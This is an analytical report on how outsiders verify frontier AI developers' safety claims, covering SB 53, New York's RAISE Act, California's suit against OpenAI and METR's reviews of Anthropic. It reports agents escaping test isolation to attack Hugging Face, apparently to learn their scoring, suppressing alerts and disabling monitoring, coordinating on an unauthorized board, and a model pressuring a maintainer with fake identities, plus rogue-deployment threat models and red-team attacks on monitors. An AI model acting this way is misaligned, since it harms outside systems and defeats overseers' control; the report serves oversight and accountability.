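California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies much more on what developers write. Large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

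Under SB 53, a developer that redacts text is claiming that the redaction is necessary. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may remove only what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years.

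Trade secrets are on the list, so a commercial reason counts here, unlike in European competition law. A developer might also write only "removed for security reasons", a type of purpose that the European Data Protection Supervisor considers too vague to test. The Act does not expressly let the Office of Emergency Services demand the original text, but under the five-year rule the text should still exist if a court orders the developer to produce it. A reviewer could then ask whether a range or a summary would have protected the secret equally well, as lawyers asked about diesel engine settings.

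The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never checked whether its statement was true would find it harder to show that the statement was reasonable. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

Commentators disagree about whether California's SB 53 provides for verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and empowering government bodies to verify what they say. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate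 as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The critics read the law more accurately, because it lets officials receive reports but does not let them test models. Even Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Most of the Act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*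 (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to station independent auditors inside the companies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, and its rule on redactions uses almost the same words (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), while California requires them to describe only how they approach those risks.

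New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with this office and renewing it every two years. The office decides what information the statement must contain, so it could ask developers which alternatives to a restriction they have tested. Neither state's law directly requires developers to disclose this. The department may pass incident reports to the state's attorney general and will publish yearly reports from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

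| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Can officials demand more information? | Yes | The Act gives no general power; the Attorney General can use subpoenas | The new office decides what the disclosure statement must contain |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes, with outside experts | The Act gives no such power | The published rules centre on disclosure |
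| Must developers justify redactions? | Signatories of the code give the AI Office unredacted frameworks | Yes, and keep the original for five years | Yes, and keep the original for five years |

Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI as well, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, but California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could investigate it using his office's ordinary powers. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

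Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns whether OpenAI's limits on its experimental models worked. The complaint says OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

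OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, so the escape is not in dispute. The court will have to decide what the company knew and whether its public statements matched it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap suggests that the public statements were incomplete, but it could partly reflect different definitions of an incident, or a wish to protect outside companies that had not yet repaired their systems. The records of each incident would show why the counts differ.

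The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and had published technical and independent reports.

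If California's case against OpenAI goes ahead, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. In the dispute over Apple's commission, internal documents that the company was ordered to produce revealed when it had made its decision. In the OpenAI case, engineers' messages from before July could show whether anyone had warned that the isolation was weak. Computer logs may be less complete than emails. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the state, OpenAI found agents able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An expert would have to check whether the agents caused any gaps in the logs.

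Whether a practice is necessary also depends on the alternatives. The state says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards from models during experiments. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. That is a reasonable argument for removing the refusals, but it does not explain why the test computers had any route to the internet. Experts could rebuild the testing environment without that route, run the same evaluation and see whether the results changed. If OpenAI says that some tests need an internet connection, the experts could ask which ones, and whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of them.

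The state has to prove its case, including that the danger to the public was unreasonable, and OpenAI does not have to prove that its testing was necessary. Inconclusive evidence about a safer design would therefore help the company. Pusateri also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A similar argument from carmakers about diesel software did not persuade the EU's highest court, though a California judge will apply different law. If other developers had the same trouble with the same precautions, the escape was harder for OpenAI to prevent, but the company also had more reason to expect it.

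## What outside reviewers have verified at frontier AI developers

California's lawsuit may eventually give independent experts access to OpenAI's records. For now, outsiders mostly learn about self-reported safety constraints from reviewers the developers have agreed to let in. One of the most active is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

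METR used to work on much weaker terms. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be described as an audit. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and worked with no formal expectation that its results would affect a release.

### The first three reviews

The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews.

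METR found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly "justified on balance" the redactions, and that the public version accurately marked where text was missing. This is fairly good evidence, because METR could compare the two versions. But METR commented only briefly on the redactions, and showing that a redaction is reasonable does not show that a smaller one would have failed.

METR agreed that the risk was low but criticised some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but had not specified which tasks it meant. METR also thought the model could in theory do some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely.

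In March 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It wrote two versions because Anthropic revised the report between 11 February and 3 March. METR again received the unredacted text, and its review also covers the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

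The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

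A small survey is weak evidence even if everyone gives the same answer. If none of n randomly chosen employees thinks the model could replace a researcher, then at 95% confidence the share of all staff who think so could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 18% with 15 respondents and 2% with 150 (both counts are invented). If one of the 15 was a blank counted by mistake, correcting the error raises the limit only to 19%. The error would matter more if the person who left the blank was the only one who would have said yes.

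METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the report. It eventually agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

The February report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal test suites. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company that omits evidence can therefore face less scrutiny than one that redacts it.

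### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better evidence for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published on 5 November 2026. The study assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models.

METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to its review of Anthropic, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

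The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025.

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Overall, METR concluded a little more cautiously that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

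The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The best models also already get most of the benchmark questions right, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

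METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and without it Anthropic would be working at about 1.18 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR's access to recent internal models changed the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the study, reports that including those models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump when Mythos appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted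 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations produced the finding.

News reports left out some of the qualifications. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had measured tasks with clear answers, and it considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

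METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The check could have let METR test a self-reported constraint directly, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company devotes as much computing power to safety as it says.

### The public risk report and the private one

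In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

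METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. If such an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), there is about a 46% chance that the true value is 2 or more and the public statement that it was below 2 is wrong. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but did not show how close to 2 that estimate was, or how uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

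In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

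### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The terms of the November assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

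METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure what to make of it. This makes the secrecy more harmful, because the redactions prevent anyone outside from giving a second opinion, which is much more useful when experts could reasonably disagree than when they would all read the evidence the same way.

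Anthropic has good reasons for keeping some of this secret. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Once Anthropic publishes a description of a training method, rivals can copy the method, and Anthropic cannot undo the disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that speed up other developers would work against that. Anthropic still let METR publish its main conclusion and say how much was missing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

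Anthropic's reason for the redactions is commercial as well as safety-related, since a method that would help its rivals catch up is also a trade secret. These mixed motives do not settle whether the redactions were necessary, so a reviewer would have to consider each item separately and look for a less restrictive way to protect it. The table gives some examples.

| What Anthropic removed | What a rival might learn | Milder alternative |
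|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | Which methods are working | Give the change since an earlier year without naming the method |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | How large Anthropic's lead is | Give a range |
| Details of bottlenecks | Which problems to work on | Show them to several outside experts |
| Forecasts for future models | What Anthropic plans to release | Publish them after the release |

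Publishing the redacted text after a delay would be especially easy to try. Rivals learn much less from forecasts for a model once it is on sale, and readers could then see how good Anthropic's predictions had been. METR and Anthropic could agree on a date for reviewing each redaction, when the company would have to justify it again or publish the text.

An independent group could also test how much the redacted material would help a rival. It could give some AI researchers the redacted assessment and others the full one, and ask both groups to plan how they would speed up the training of a model. If judges who did not know which version each researcher had seen rated the plans equally good, the redactions protected very little. The researchers would have to keep the material secret and stay away from rival companies for a time, a restriction like the one the authorities want for the staff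 of Google's search committee. Few qualified researchers would agree to that, so the test may be expensive.

Developers could also share evidence privately with one another. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this has proved very difficult and would exclude scientists outside the companies. It also would not meet Anthropic's objection, because the recipients would be the developers Anthropic does not want to help. Showing the evidence to a government avoids that problem. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

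### Test environments that were not isolated

Several developers had said or assumed that the environments where they tested dangerous abilities were isolated, but in the summer of 2026 it became clear that some were not.

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. In August it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

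Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

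Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer outside the test into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but in the other companies' cases the public relied on what the developers disclosed or confirmed. The public therefore cannot tell how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

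These failures are easier to test for than most claims in this field. Before each experiment, an auditor could check whether the test computers can reach anything outside, much as the CNIL's inspectors visited bing.com to see which cookies it placed. The auditor would not have to judge how dangerous the model was or read its training data. The check would have to be repeated whenever engineers changed the set-up, because the error at Anthropic was in the configuration, not in the idea of isolating the model.

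METR had warned of a related danger a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not yet make it very hard to shut down, and that this would change substantially in the coming months. The July attack differed somewhat from what METR had described, because the agents were part of a test that OpenAI had started, but it supported METR's view that agents could do a great deal without their developer noticing.

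### Confirming the evidence or testing it another way

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading developers, distinguishes between assessments that confirm a developer's work and assessments that test it by other methods. To confirm a risk report, a reviewer checks whether its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion. Testing by other methods can uncover something the developer did not know.

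METR's May review mainly checked survey results. It found a mistake by recounting the answers, but checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed an error that ran through the whole survey. METR ultimately found its own tests of Opus 4.6 more persuasive than the survey.

METR has also attacked developers' safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* records that a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but that METR had not verified this.

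Like Edward Felten's program for Windows, such an attack can refute a company's claim but cannot confirm it.

A second method can also help to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Suppose that a developer finds a incidents in its logs, a reviewer searches the same period independently and finds b, and c incidents are on both lists. The estimated total is:

a × b ÷ c.

In an invented example, a developer finds 12 incidents, a reviewer finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 20, and since the two have found 16 between them, about four are still missing. The reviewer can make this estimate only by searching for incidents as well as reading the developer's list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, for example because an agent has switched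 off the logs.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

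METR had far more data for its November assessment than outside testers typically get, but the assessment lasted eleven weeks and relied on Anthropic to supply the data, so it would probably rank near the lower end of the scale. The levels would make it harder for a company to call a short review an audit without saying what kind. However, a high level would indicate only how well an auditor could check a claim, not whether the claim was worth making.

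A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that many companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. METR tried to do this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though it did not publish its prompts or code.

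Auditors can already check a claim as precise as "the test computers had no internet connection." They would need the research that Cotra describes before they could usefully judge a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It says it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That makes it more financially independent than the accounting firm that Facebook hired to assess its privacy programme, but companies do give METR large amounts of free computing on their models, which it uses for evaluations and research.

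METR depends on developers more for access than for money. After assessing the four companies in spring 2026, it described how this dependence affected its work. Each company could withdraw without public notice at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to the main question.

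The results are harder to interpret because companies could leave the review. All four companies METR named stayed to the end, but a reader cannot know whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although having reviewed four developers at once, it was unusually well placed to say whether one managed without a restriction that another called necessary. Such comparisons had been some of the best evidence in the disputes over Apple's products.

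METR gained more freedom to publish. Some companies had the right to approve its earlier evaluations, but none had the right to approve the spring report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication. For the November assessment, METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

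Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to decline the job.

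METR's record is some evidence that it is not simply trying to please Anthropic. In May it rejected the company's argument, and in November it said that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold by mid-July. But the published reviews cannot show how many criticisms METR left out, and its record does not answer Gyges's point about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Those officials can rely on the law if a bank refuses to cooperate, whereas METR could not stop Anthropic from dropping the check on its computing power.

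In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has begun talks with several other organisations. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Using several evaluators would reduce the risk that one misses something or becomes too friendly with the company, if each can publish its own view.

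### Which kinds of evidence reviewers have had

METR has had access to several of the kinds of evidence that courts and regulators used in earlier disputes, but it usually had neither the power to demand that evidence nor the freedom to publish it. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This may be a way to combine METR's experience with the AI Office's legal powers, which METR lacks.

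| Kind of evidence | Earlier example | What reviewers at AI developers have had | What has been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Apple's records on its commission | Unredacted risk reports and much internal data | A court-ordered search, and the right to publish the most informative evidence |
| Staff | Allchin's cross-examination in the Microsoft case | About fifteen interviews in the November assessment, and written answers in earlier reviews | Testimony under oath |
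| Models or products | Twenty diesel cars in three laboratories | The most capable internal models of four companies in spring 2026, with their raw reasoning | Unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn |
| Prototypes | Felten's removal program | Attacks on monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI | A working version of a milder restriction, tested against the company's own |
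| Comparison across companies | Browser engines on Android and the iPhone | METR's view inside four developers | A published comparison of their restrictions |
| Compulsory powers | The French authority's questions about Apple's privacy settings | None for METR; the European Commission and California's Attorney General have some | A reviewer with both METR's access and the power to demand more |
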